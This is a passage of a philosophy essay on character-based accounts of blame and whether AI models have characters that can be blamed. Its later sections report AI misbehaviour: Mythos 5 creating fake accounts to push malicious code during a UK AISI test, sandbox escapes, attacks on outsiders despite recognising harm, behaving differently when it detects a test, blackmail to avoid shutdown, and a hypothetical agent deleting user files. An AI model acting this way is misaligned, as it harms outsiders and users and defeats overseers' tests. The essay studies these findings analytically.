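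The philosopher George Sher objects that this reply would make too many people blameworthy. Almost anyone would do almost any kind of bad thing in *some* circumstances, so if such tendencies were enough for blame, we would all be to blame for things we have never done. Kauppinen answers that the thesis concerns only traits people have shown. It is partly luck whether you ever face the situation that brings out the worst in you, but he sees no reason why that luck should excuse you if luck in your character does not.

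That answers Sher's objection, but another problem remains. If every bad act reveals a bad trait unless force or ignorance explains it, we can invent a trait for each act, such as a tendency to swear at Penn Station when late for a train. Attributing the swearing to this trait just repeats that he swore. In *Of Liberty and Necessity*, a chapter of the *Enquiry*, Hume mentions an obliging man who gives a rude answer because he has a toothache. He compares such lapses to a clock that stops because of a speck of dust, to show that even surprising behavior has regular causes. But we still need to decide whether to attribute the rude answer to the man or to the toothache. To say that an act was out of character, we need a description of the character that does not depend on that one act, such as how the man usually behaves when he is in pain.

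### Resentment and lost trust

Kauppinen's other reply is that people use the word "blame" for two different things, and that the Character Thesis is true of only one of them.

*Reactive blame* consists of emotions such as resentment and indignation at the ill will or disregard that someone showed in a particular act. These emotions come with an "RSVP", a phrase Kauppinen borrows from Stephen Darwall. The person who resents you demands that you recognize what you did, feel guilty and make amends.

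*Relational blame* consists of changes in how you relate to the person you blame. Kauppinen takes this idea from T. M. Scanlon. Suppose you discover that a friend makes fun of you behind your back. You stop trusting him, and you no longer enjoy his company or take pleasure in his successes. You may not be angry or want an answer from him. Scanlon thinks you still blame him, because you have changed your attitude to him in response to what his behavior showed about his attitude to you.

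Kauppinen thinks both kinds of blame exist, because there are two corresponding kinds of forgiveness, though philosophers usually treat these as rival theories of blame. In his example, a husband has a brief affair and is deeply sorry. His wife is furious, but after a while she stops resenting him. She still does not fully trust him, and they plan their life around the children instead of each other. Years later, the wariness may disappear too. If it never does, her sister might reasonably ask why she still blames him.

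Someone could reply that the wife has stopped blaming him but is still hurt, or is being careful. Lost trust does not always involve blame. If your father develops dementia, you may stop trusting him with money without blaming him. Scanlon can explain the difference, because he counts a change in the relationship as blame only if it responds to a judgment that the other person's attitudes have damaged it, and your father's attitude to you has not changed. But this means you cannot tell from withdrawn trust alone whether someone is blaming a person.

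Kauppinen proposes that only relational blame targets character, which makes the objections easier to answer. When we learn that a criminal grew up around alcohol and violence, it may be fair to resent him less. But if he still habitually disregards other people, we can reasonably keep our distance. When a kind friend makes a cruel remark out of character, we can resent it and demand an apology without changing the friendship.

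Kauppinen disagrees with Scanlon about that last case. Scanlon holds that the attitude shown in the remark is enough to justify relational blame, even if it was passing. Kauppinen thinks we do not, and should not, change our relationship with a friend who makes fun of us once, unless it reveals something about them we had not suspected. He is probably right about small offences. But if a friend betrays you to save himself, you may never trust him again, even if you are sure he would not do it twice.

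The narrower thesis is more plausible, but it does not cover resentment, demands for an apology or punishment. A bad character may therefore justify avoiding someone but not punishing them.

### Watson, Smith and Sher

Gary Watson's distinction between attributability and accountability, which he called the two faces of responsibility, is similar. As Levy explains in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, Watson holds that an act is attributable to a person if it expresses who she is and "where she stands on questions of value".

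Okamura (2023), in *Hume's Passion-Based Account of Moral Responsibility*, classifies Hume's theory as mainly one of attributability. Cowardice, for example, reflects badly on a coward, but we should not necessarily penalize him for it. Control matters more to accountability because we don't usually penalize people for what they cannot control. If Okamura is right, Hume and the defender of an act-based account may not always disagree, since Hume may be describing what an act shows about a person, while the defender may be describing when it is fair to punish them.

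Angela Smith rejects this solution because she thinks answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. In her view, people are responsible for much that they do not choose. Suppose you forget a close friend's birthday. You did not choose to forget, and you could not have decided at that moment to remember. But what we notice, remember and neglect often reflects how important we think things are, so your friend can reasonably ask whether you care about her. Smith therefore holds people responsible for most of their desires, emotions and beliefs.

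Sher criticized Hume's explanation of why we blame people for their acts, but he agrees with Hume that we can blame people for traits they cannot control. In his book *In Praise of Blame* (2006), he argues that blaming someone involves believing that they have acted badly or have a bad character, and wishing that this were not so. On this view, acts and traits are separate targets of blame. A cruel man may be to blame for being cruel, but if he hits someone, we can blame him for hitting them without first tracing the blow to his cruelty.

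### The character theory of criminal excuses

Some legal theorists have used Hume's ideas to explain why criminal courts accept excuses. George Fletcher, in *Rethinking Criminal Law* (1978), argued that an excuse blocks the inference from a wrongful act to the character of the person who did it. We can normally infer that a bank teller who hands the bank's money to a stranger is dishonest, but if the stranger had a gun, we can infer nothing about the teller's honesty. Michael Bayles defended an explicitly Humean version in *Character, Purpose, and Criminal Responsibility* (1982). On his view, people deserve blame and punishment for their undesirable traits, and their acts are evidence of those traits. This helps explain why the law usually treats intentional harm as worse than careless harm, since hurting someone on purpose reveals a worse trait.

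Michael Moore, in *Choice, Character, and Excuse* (1990), argued that the theory is wrong about two kinds of people. An honest accountant who steals once, out of character, deserves punishment for the theft. A vicious man who has never committed a crime deserves no punishment, however certain we are of his vices. If acts are only evidence of character, it is hard to see why the state should have to wait for an act when it has other good evidence, such as a diary or a psychological test. Moore thinks the law should punish people for wrongs they chose to commit, and excuse them if they lacked the capacity or a fair opportunity to choose otherwise.

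Fletcher answered the point about evidence by arguing that limiting the court to the act in the indictment protects people's privacy, because the state cannot investigate their whole moral worth. This is a good reason for the limit, but it does not seem to be the main one. If the police found proof of a man's malice without invading his privacy, it would still be unjust to imprison him before he had done anything.

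Duff, who described the case of the damaged car, made a different criticism of the theory in *Choice, Character, and Criminal Liability* (1993). He doubted that a criminal act is merely a symptom of something hidden behind it. When a man attacks someone with a knife, the attack itself shows his contempt for the victim's life, and a court can condemn him for it without finding out whether he felt the same way last year. If the theory requires a settled trait, it has to excuse people whose crimes are out of character, but if it requires only the attitude shown in the crime, it no longer has much to do with character in the ordinary sense.

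These objections are stronger in law than in private life. You may avoid a man because you think he is malicious, without his permission or a trial. A criminal conviction imposes a penalty and requires him to answer for something in particular. It is much closer to what Kauppinen calls reactive blame, which Kauppinen does not claim is directed at character.

### Does the trait have to be endorsed, or sensitive to reasons?

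Character-based accounts and related views differ over when an act can count against a person. Some require that the person endorse the act, meaning that it fits with what they value. Others require that the act be *sensitive to reasons*, meaning that it depends on the person's judgments and could in principle change if those judgments changed.

| View | What the act must express | Must the person endorse it? | Must it be sensitive to reasons? |
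| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hume, and Kauppinen on relational blame | A quality of mind, which can include folly | No | No |
| Fletcher and Bayles | An undesirable trait | No | No |
| Watson on attributability | What the person values | Yes, in the sense that it reflects their values | Not as a separate condition |
| Angela Smith | The person's judgments about what matters | No | Yes |
| Scanlon | What the person treats as a reason | No | Yes |

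Hume's, Watson's and Smith's views differ on some cases. A kleptomaniac who hates her urge to steal has a lasting tendency to steal, so on Hume's view her thefts seem to count against her. On Watson's view they are not attributable to her, because they do not express what she values. The friend who forgets a birthday may sincerely value the friendship, but Smith would ask him to answer for forgetting. A man who is slow to understand things has a fault on Hume's view, but Smith would probably not hold it against him, because nobody can be argued out of being slow.

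Hume's undemanding standard lets his theory apply widely, but it also leaves a gap that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards as serious. It doesn't explain why we generally exempt small children and people with severe mental illness from blame, since they too can have lasting tendencies to do harm. Hume requires the target of blame to be a "person or creature endow'd with thought and consciousness", which excludes stones and storms but not toddlers. Okamura doubts that Hume can exclude even inanimate objects by looking only at how causes, qualities and their bearers are related. A bottle of good wine has a lasting quality that gives people pleasure, but nobody thinks it deserves moral credit. On Okamura's reading, Hume distinguishes people from bottles by the fact that we respond to people with love, hatred, pride and shame.

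The usual way to fill the gap is to add a requirement of rational self-control, so that only someone who can understand moral demands and act on them is open to blame. The encyclopedia entry suggests another solution, closer to Hume. He thought that people develop and keep many of their virtues by learning to see themselves as others see them, and by feeling pride or shame at what they see. Infants and people with severe mental illness may be unable to do this. On this proposal, only someone who can blame others and themselves can be a proper target of blame.

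## Whether a model has a character that its outputs express

In some ways, it is easier to find out whether a language model has a character than whether a person does. To judge whether an act was out of character, you need to know what the agent is usually like, which is hard to establish for people. Nobody can send Kauppinen back to the elevator at Penn Station a thousand times, with the same pram and the same train to catch, and count how often he swears. Testers can do almost exactly this with a model by restoring a situation and running the model again, and they can also change one detail and rerun it.

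### Counting a tendency

Models can behave differently in the same situation. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, was less inclined than earlier models to escape from its sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, in controlled tests. If the earlier models had the same opportunities to escape, the difference must lie in the models.

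Such tendencies persist across conversations because a new conversation uses the same weights. Researchers can also look for tendencies that nobody has complained about yet. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes Bloom, an open-source tool that generates tests for any behavioral trait a researcher chooses.

The invented coding agent deleted files without permission in 3 of 1,000 test runs. This count is compatible with a range of true rates p, which is usually calculated as follows. The lower end is the rate at which only 2.5 percent of 1,000-run tests would produce three or more runs with deletions, and the upper end is the rate at which only 2.5 percent would produce three or fewer.

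Σ (k = 3 to 1000) C(1000, k) p^k (1 − p)^(1000 − k) = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.06%

Σ (k = 0 to 3) C(1000, k) p^k (1 − p)^(1000 − k) = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.87%

The 95 percent interval therefore runs from about 0.06 to 0.87 percent. Over 100,000 customer runs, that is about 60 to 870 deletions.

A test with no deletions would not have settled the matter either. If the true rate is p, the chance of no deletions in 1,000 runs is (1 − p)^1000, which equals 5 percent when p is about 0.3 percent. So a developer who saw no deletions could not confidently rule out a rate of 3 in 1,000. Some tendencies are much rarer. Anthropic found certain kinds of misbehavior by its model Mythos 5.1 in less than 0.01 percent of the outputs it monitored. At a rate of 0.01 percent, the behavior would not appear in about nine out of ten tests of this size.

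The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and that customers' tasks resemble the test tasks. If a customer has an unusual folder structure, the developer's 1,000 runs may be a poor guide to what the agent will do there.

We speak of a person's character partly because their tendencies are correlated. Someone who lies about his expenses is probably more likely than most people to lie about why he was late. A measurable tendency alone is not enough for character, since a dishwasher can have a measurable tendency to leak.

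There is some evidence that models' tendencies are also connected to one another. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not mention them. The retrained model also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. In about 20 percent of its answers to a set of selected questions, it gave malicious advice, wrote that AI should enslave humans, or did something similar. The original model gave no such answers. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a class on computer security, the effect disappeared. The model had apparently picked up something like a willingness to harm the user, rather than a habit of writing bad code.

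In *Persona Vectors*, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that two small open models have patterns of internal activity corresponding to malice, flattery and making things up. When they artificially strengthened one of these patterns, the model showed more of the trait. Hume thought that an agent is responsible for an act only if it comes from a lasting cause in the agent, and these researchers have located something of that kind, which they can strengthen or weaken.

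### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 an exercise in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately left the internet connection on, and the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off.

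In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. It created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants into helping. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the maintainer's project did not accept the code. It also quotes the institute admitting that its own choices in setting up the test partly enabled the behavior, and Anthropic calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

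Dishonesty is a vice, a trait of character, but Anthropic used the word to describe what the model did. Honest people occasionally do dishonest things, so one bad run cannot show that a model is dishonest. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether the run was an exception. They used 100 simulated scenarios in which a model has already failed at a cybersecurity task and could attack an outsider's software instead. They counted how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider, and read the models' written reasoning to see why they did not try in the other cases.

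| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it held back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
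| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Mythos 5 did this kind of thing more often than not, so its behavior in July was in character in the ordinary sense. But all 100 scenarios were cybersecurity tasks that had been going badly, so they support a narrow description, such as "attacks outsiders when it is stuck on a hacking task", much better than a broad one, such as "dishonest".

### Saying one thing and doing another

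In an earlier experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues compared the model's actions with its judgments. When a task produces more text than a model can take in, software replaces the earlier text with a summary, and the model continues from that. The researchers went back to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and edited the summary, adding as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue with simulated tools, so that nobody could be harmed, or asked it about the maintainer.

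After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds, but even with all 16 additions, it still attacked every time. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Five other models, made by Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people, and only Opus 5.5 did not. But the result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions.

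We usually judge people by what they do. If a man condemns tax evasion but cheats on his own taxes, we judge him by the cheating. This assumes he has one real opinion about tax evasion, which either his speeches or his tax returns reveal. Mythos 5's answers and its attacks both came from the same weights, and there may be no further fact about which of them expresses its real opinion. If a model's character is the pattern of its dispositions across many prompts, both belong to it. Mythos 5 tends to recognize harm when someone asks about it and tends to disregard harm while working on a difficult task, though only its behavior during the task matters to the maintainer.

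Weakness of will does not describe this failing very well, because a weak-willed person knows at the time that he is doing wrong, and the models often did not consider the matter. Depending on the model, explicit reasoning about real-world harm appeared in only 11 to 57 percent of the runs in which the model attacked. On Angela Smith's view, what people fail to notice can count against them because it reflects what they care about. If anything similar is true of models, their lack of reasoning about harm during the task is better evidence of their character than their answers afterwards.

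Self-deception is a closer comparison. Mythos 5 often wrote that the maintainer was simulated, and gave bad reasons for it. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 clearly invalid arguments of this sort. Every one they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real, which would make the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model, including less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability does not explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that the motive is to complete the task.

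We would count this as a flaw of character in a person. The evidence is less direct for a model, because the written reasoning and the answers both come from the model under investigation, and the researchers had no independent way to check whether either reflects what produced the attack.

### Tests, prompts and narrow traits

Most of the evidence for stable traits comes from tests, and models are getting better at recognizing when they are being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 unexpectedly scored 0 percent on the company's existing tests of misalignment, meaning behavior its developers don't intend. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* attributes this score to the model having become much better at recognizing tests.

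The same problem affects the table of attack rates. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 considered the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs. Later Claude models, which attacked rarely or never, did so far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not determine whether the later models had better tendencies or were better at detecting tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about this.

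Suspicion can also distort the results in the other direction. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated. It may have attacked more readily because it had concluded that nobody would be hurt.

Awareness of being tested may also affect a model's choices without appearing in its written reasoning. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a measure that Anthropic takes from a model's internal activity. By this measure, in 43 percent of Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic does not say how much this changed the model's behavior, or whether it made the behavior better or worse.

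This evidence shows that testers may have measured how a model behaves when observed, while the person whose files are at risk needs to know how it behaves otherwise. It does not show that models lack a character, because a person who behaves well only when watched still has a character, though not a very good one.

Models also change their behavior when their instructions change. These include the system prompt, the standing instructions a deployer gives a model before the user writes anything. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more often follows system prompt instructions to assert things it knows to be false. Willingness to lie when instructed could itself be a character trait, since some employees will lie if their boss tells them to and others will refuse. But if all of a model's other tendencies changed with every new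 set of instructions, obedience would be its only lasting trait.

The strongest evidence against broad traits comes from attempts to create them. In an Anthropic study, models from several companies blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid shutdown. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* reports that training models on similar scenarios suppressed the measured behavior but did not reduce misalignment in audits kept separate from the training. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a model trained on documents about misaligned AI behaved worse in situations resembling those documents. The effect tended to disappear after later reasoning training and did not carry over to more realistic tests with conversations and agents.

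These results are hard to reconcile with those of Betley and colleagues, in which narrow training had very broad effects. Some of a model's tendencies seem to spread across many subjects while others stay limited to the subjects covered in training, and researchers often can't tell which will spread without testing.

Human character may also be inconsistent across situations. In the 1920s the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. They reported in *Studies in Deceit* (1928) that a child's dishonesty in one setting poorly predicted dishonesty in another. We still blame people, so broad traits can't be necessary for blame. But a character-based account becomes less informative as the traits become narrower. Knowing that a model is dishonest helps you predict its behavior in many situations, but a trait like "creates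 fake accounts when stuck on a hacking exercise" comes close to being invented for a single act.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes misalignment that pervades a model's behavior from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It lists as one limitation of its assessment that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

### Weights, persona or instance

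The name "Mythos 5" can refer to several things, and it is not obvious which of them has the character.

The weights last longest and contribute to every output, but they can produce many characters. A model asked to write a murderer's lines in a play will write them, and this doesn't make it murderous any more than it would a playwright. If a model's character included everything its weights could produce under some instructions, it would include almost every trait and its opposite.

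An instance is one run of the model, with its own instructions, conversation and notes. One such instance attacked the maintainer's project. Instances can also develop tendencies that a fresh run lacks. Järviniemi and colleagues found that as the task went on, Mythos 5 answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this. If Chamberlain is right that Hume's "durable principles" need to last only a little longer than the act, an instance might have a quality of mind that counts. But an instance ends with its task, so there would be nothing left to distrust or avoid.

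The persona is the way a model behaves under its normal instructions, such as the helpful assistant that most users meet. It is a better candidate because it lasts from one conversation to the next, it is what testers mostly measure, and people can change how they deal with it. But its boundaries are unclear, because the deployer's instructions help create it. If the deployer of the coding agent told it never to leave a task unfinished, and this tripled the rate of deletions, the developer's 1,000 runs would have measured a different persona from the one that deleted the customer's files.

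A product name does not always identify a persona either. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model and that Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. A safeguard outside the model that stops a dangerous output makes the product safer, but it does not make the model less inclined to produce that output.

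### Was the deletion in character?

The agent's weights, input and settings fix the probability of every possible output, so the fact that they fixed the probability of the deletion doesn't show that the deletion was in character. In the softmax formula, exp(z/T) is greater than zero for any score, so every possible text has some chance of appearing unless the software discards the least likely tokens. If a fixed probability were enough, the agent would be acting in character whether it deleted the files, backed them up or ignored them and wrote a poem. No model's output could then be excused as out of character, as Hume could excuse a kind man's rude answer. Sher worried that almost anyone would do almost anything in some circumstances. For a language model this is close to a mathematical fact, even if the circumstances stay the same.

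If only typical outputs count as in character, a deletion in 3 of 1,000 runs does not count, and we cannot blame the agent's character for it. But rare and unpredictable harms led Matthias to believe in a responsibility gap. If the agent deleted files in half its runs, the developer would notice early in testing and would clearly be to blame for releasing it. We could therefore blame the agent's character mainly in cases where the developer is already to blame and there is no gap to fill.

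The best solution is to define a model's character as the way its behavior responds to reasons across many inputs, rather than by how often it behaves a certain way. An output then expresses the model's character if it fits that pattern, however rare the output is. Similarly, we call people callous because their behavior changes little when others have more to lose, not because they hurt others in more than a certain percentage of their encounters.

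For example, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same attack rate in the table, because neither ever tried to deliver malicious code. But Opus 5.5 mostly held back on the ground that an attack would be harmful or out of bounds, and GPT-5.5 mostly because of practical obstacles. If those reasons actually stopped them, you would expect GPT-5.5 to attack once the obstacles were gone and Opus 5.5 to keep holding back. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that the reasons were often mixed and hard to interpret, but someone could test this prediction.

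The coding agent's developer could start by looking for circumstances that make deletion more likely. Suppose the records show that the disk filled up in only 5 of the 1,000 runs, including all 3 with deletions. That would explain why the agent usually left the files alone when the developer repeated the tasks. It would also mean that deletion is rare overall but quite typical of the agent when it runs out of space. Five runs are too few to establish this, but the developer can now fill the disk on purpose in further runs and count the deletions.

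The developer can then vary how much a deletion would help the agent finish its task and how much it would harm the user. If the agent deletes more often when deletion helps, but no less often when the files are the only copy of a thesis, even a rare deletion expresses disregard for the user. If it also deletes much less often when the files matter more, it gives the user's interests some weight, though perhaps not enough.

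Mythos 5 did badly on a test like this. It attacked just as often when it had evidence that its target was a real person, while an explicit prohibition reduced the attacks from every run to 3 in 25. In the larger set of scenarios, practical obstacles were the main reason it held back. Most of us would think a person ruthless if they responded to orders and obstacles but not to the fact that someone would get hurt.

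A third possible result is that the agent deletes files at the same low rate whatever it stands to gain and whatever the user stands to lose. The deletion would then be noise, like a bad draw from the softmax probabilities, and would show only that the agent is unreliable. Anthropic lists research on whether models will fail by being a "hot mess", taking nonsensical actions that serve no goal. If models do fail this way, the appeal to character will not help with many of the harms they cause.

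In practice, a rare expression of disregard can be very hard to tell from noise. The developer would need about 8,000 runs under each set of circumstances to detect reliably that a change in circumstances had doubled the rate of deletions from 0.3 to 0.6 percent. For a doubling from 0.01 to 0.02 percent, it would need more than 200,000 under each.

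## Whether something that neither chooses nor suffers can be blamed

Even if the developer of the coding agent runs these tests and finds that the deletions express disregard for users, it might still be wrong to blame the agent. A toddler who drops a guest's phone in the bath to see the splash also shows little regard for the guest, but we don't blame the toddler. The two main arguments for exempting AI models as well are that a model never commits itself to anything it does and that it cannot suffer.

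### Sampling and authorship

The engineer Joseph Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, makes the argument about commitment. It has four premises.

1. Only an agent whose actions express commitments can be morally responsible.
2. An agent can have commitments only if its mental states have meaning for the agent itself and it can regard its actions as its own.
3. This kind of agency is what free will consists in, in the sense that matters for responsibility.
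4. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, lack both the meaning and the ability to regard actions as their own.

Keshet concludes that these models are not proper targets of blame or praise, although we can still judge their outputs right or wrong.

A liar has made a commitment, though a bad one, and you can ask him to justify the lie or take it back. Someone who hurts you during an epileptic seizure has made no commitment. Keshet explains meaning by contrasting a person with a thermometer. If you think there is a dog in the yard and there isn't, you are mistaken. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature has malfunctioned, but it isn't mistaken, because its reading is about the temperature only for the people who use it. Philosophers call the meaning of your thought intrinsic and the meaning of the thermometer's reading derived.

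The conclusion follows without the premise about free will, so defending a different theory of free will doesn't refute the argument. But that premise explains the paper's title. Keshet denies that a model chooses when it responds to the same prompt in different ways, although the responses look a little like choices, because "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". Reasoning models may write several candidate answers and keep the most frequent one, but he considers this statistical selection too, because the model doesn't recognize the candidates as competing reasons.

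Hume would agree about randomness, since he thought that nobody is at fault for a chance act. But a character-based account bases blame on the model's dispositions, not on the random draw. If a model attacks outsiders in 60 percent of runs, the draw explains why it attacked in one run and not another, but the model's dispositions explain why it attacks in 60 percent of runs rather than none. Keshet's point about sampling therefore counts against blaming the model only if the harmful output was noise.

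Most character-based accounts also reject the premise about commitment. Hume thinks we blame people for folly, and nobody is committed to being foolish. Angela Smith thinks you can be answerable for forgetting a friend's birthday. A callous man can be blamed without regarding his callousness as his own, since he may never have noticed it. Watson is closer to Keshet, because he thinks an act is attributable to you only if it expresses what you value.

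The requirement that an agent's internal states mean something is harder to reject, because the traits for which we blame people are mostly attitudes to something. Contempt is contempt for someone, and callousness is indifference to other people's interests. A falling rock is indifferent to your interests only in the sense that it has no attitudes at all. If the coding agent's internal states are about the user's files only in the way a thermometer's reading is about the temperature, then "disregard for the user" is just our description of a pattern in its behavior.

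### Do the model's states mean anything to it?

Keshet bases his claim that language models don't understand words mainly on how developers train them. A model learns to predict the next token in human text, so he thinks it learns which words go together but not what they mean. He relies on John Searle, who argued that following rules for manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding, and on Stevan Harnad, who argued that symbols need some connection to the world beyond other symbols. Some models also process images or sound, but Keshet replies that they often underuse these inputs and rely on text.

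This description of current models is incomplete. Keshet writes that sampling plays no part in training, but in reinforcement learning a model samples outputs and the training process strengthens whatever led to the better ones. A coding agent's commands also change real files, and it then reads the results, so the word "file" is connected to actual files as well as to other words. This doesn't prove that the word means anything to the agent, but it weakens the comparison with a system that only shuffles text.

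In an appendix, Keshet replies to functionalists, who think a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, whether in a brain or in a computer. On their view, a network with the right organization would have real beliefs and commitments. Keshet answers that behaving like a person does not show that a system's states mean anything to it. But functionalists can agree, because they care about what happens between input and output. He also says no functional organization is enough by itself, which is what functionalists deny. He allows that intrinsic meaning might have a physical basis but doesn't say what a brain has that a transformer lacks.

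Keshet also replies to compatibilists, who think an act can be free even if earlier events determined it, as long as it had the right kind of cause, typically a process that responds to reasons. He accepts this standard but thinks models fail it because statistical correlations govern what they do. The correlations alone don't show this, since a description of a brain in terms of its cells doesn't mention reasons either. Tests like those on Mythos 5 can show whether a model's behavior responds to reasons, and although Mythos 5 did badly, another model might do well. But Keshet also requires an agent to recognize reasons *as* reasons, which such tests can't establish.

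His reply about moral reasoning is better. A model may write that people ought to keep their promises and later justify breaking one, without treating either statement as binding. Mythos 5 fit this description in the experiments, because it called the attack harmful when researchers asked about it and carried it out anyway. People are inconsistent too, but a hypocrite confronted with what he said last week will usually feel some pressure to explain himself.

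### The taxi that runs a man over

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) defend the opposite conclusion in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*. Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit, finds a man lying in a narrow lane at night. Travis can't drive around him, turning back would take time, and nobody is watching, so he runs the man over. Tesber is a self-driving taxi whose main goal is also profit. It detects the man, infers that running him over is the most efficient option, and does so. If Travis is blameworthy because he is indifferent to moral considerations, Tesber seems blameworthy too.

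An obvious objection is that Travis is really indifferent, while Tesber is only metaphorically indifferent. Altehenger and colleagues answer it using a theory from Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* (2014), which says that caring about something means desiring it for its own sake. On this theory, someone is to blame for an act if a desire for something bad, or the lack of a desire for something good, explains it. Whether Tesber can be to blame therefore depends partly on whether it can have desires, and there are four main theories of what a desire is.

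| Theory | What it is to desire something | Does Tesber desire profit? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functionalist | To tend to do whatever you believe will bring it about | Yes |
| Teleofunctionalist | To have a state whose function is to cause such behavior, where the function can come from evolution, learning or design | Yes |
| Reward | To have a learning system that tends to reinforce what you did when you register that you got it | Yes, if Tesber learns in this way |
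| Phenomenological | To tend to feel pleasure when you believe it has happened | Unknown, since nobody knows which physical systems can have feelings |

Arpaly and Schroeder themselves hold the reward theory, which creates a difficulty for language models. Altehenger and colleagues imagine that Tesber keeps learning while it drives, but the coding agent's weights are fixed, so nothing reinforces its behavior while the customer uses it. On the reward theory, the agent may have had desires during training and lost them when it was released. That would be a strange reason to excuse it, so a defender would do better to rely on the functionalist theory.

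But on the functionalist theory, a great many things have desires. A cat wants to catch birds and has no desire to do what is morally right, so a defender must also explain why the cat is not to blame for killing a robin.

Altehenger and colleagues argue only that AI systems can be blameworthy in the attributability sense. This kind of blame is a negative judgment of the agent and disapproval of what it did. It involves no resentment, and the agent need not deserve punishment or owe anyone a justification. They accept that if the responsibility gap is about whom to punish or who has to explain, their argument does not help to close it.

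### Must a target of blame be able to suffer?

Sparrow thinks the gap is about punishment. In his view, to hold someone responsible is to treat them as a proper target of blame or praise, and therefore of punishment or reward. A murderer the police never catch is still guilty, because it would be appropriate to punish him. But if we can't even imagine punishing a machine, it makes no sense to call it guilty.

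Sparrow doubts that an army could punish a robot by docking its wages, locking it up, sending electric shocks through its damage sensors or destroying it. He thinks punishment has to make the offender suffer, and in a way that moves us. It would not satisfy a grieving relative to hear that the weapon is "suffering" because nobody has oiled its gears, or because it can't go online to play chess. If we had really punished a machine for a bombing and then discovered that another weapon nearby was responsible, we would feel that we had seriously wronged the first machine and owed it compensation. A machine that could suffer like this would be a full moral person, and there would be no point in sending it to war to spare human soldiers.

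One can doubt both that blame requires punishment and that punishment requires suffering. You can blame a friend for mocking you behind your back without thinking anyone should punish him. Or suppose a brain injury leaves a man unable to feel pain or distress, but as clever and malicious as before. If he then kills someone, most people would still blame him. Sparrow could answer that prison would harm this man by taking away his liberty, even if he didn't mind. But then punishment would require only that he have interests others can set back, and suffering is just one example of such a setback. Sparrow admits in a note that punishment may not require suffering if its purpose is to reform the offender.

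*Punishing Robots*, a reply to Sparrow, takes this further. People usually give four purposes for punishment: incapacitation, rehabilitation, deterrence and retribution. An army can incapacitate a robot by switching it off, rehabilitate it by retraining it, and deter it by threatening its goals. For example, if a commander orders a robot to clear a house of armed fighters without killing more than three unarmed people, each unarmed death makes failure more likely, so the robot has a reason to avoid it. The paper concedes that a robot that reaches the last room without having killed any unarmed people might simply throw grenades into it. Only retribution is impossible, and the paper argues that it matters little compared with saving lives. States often give it up for peace, as the Allies did when they gave Emperor Hirohito immunity.

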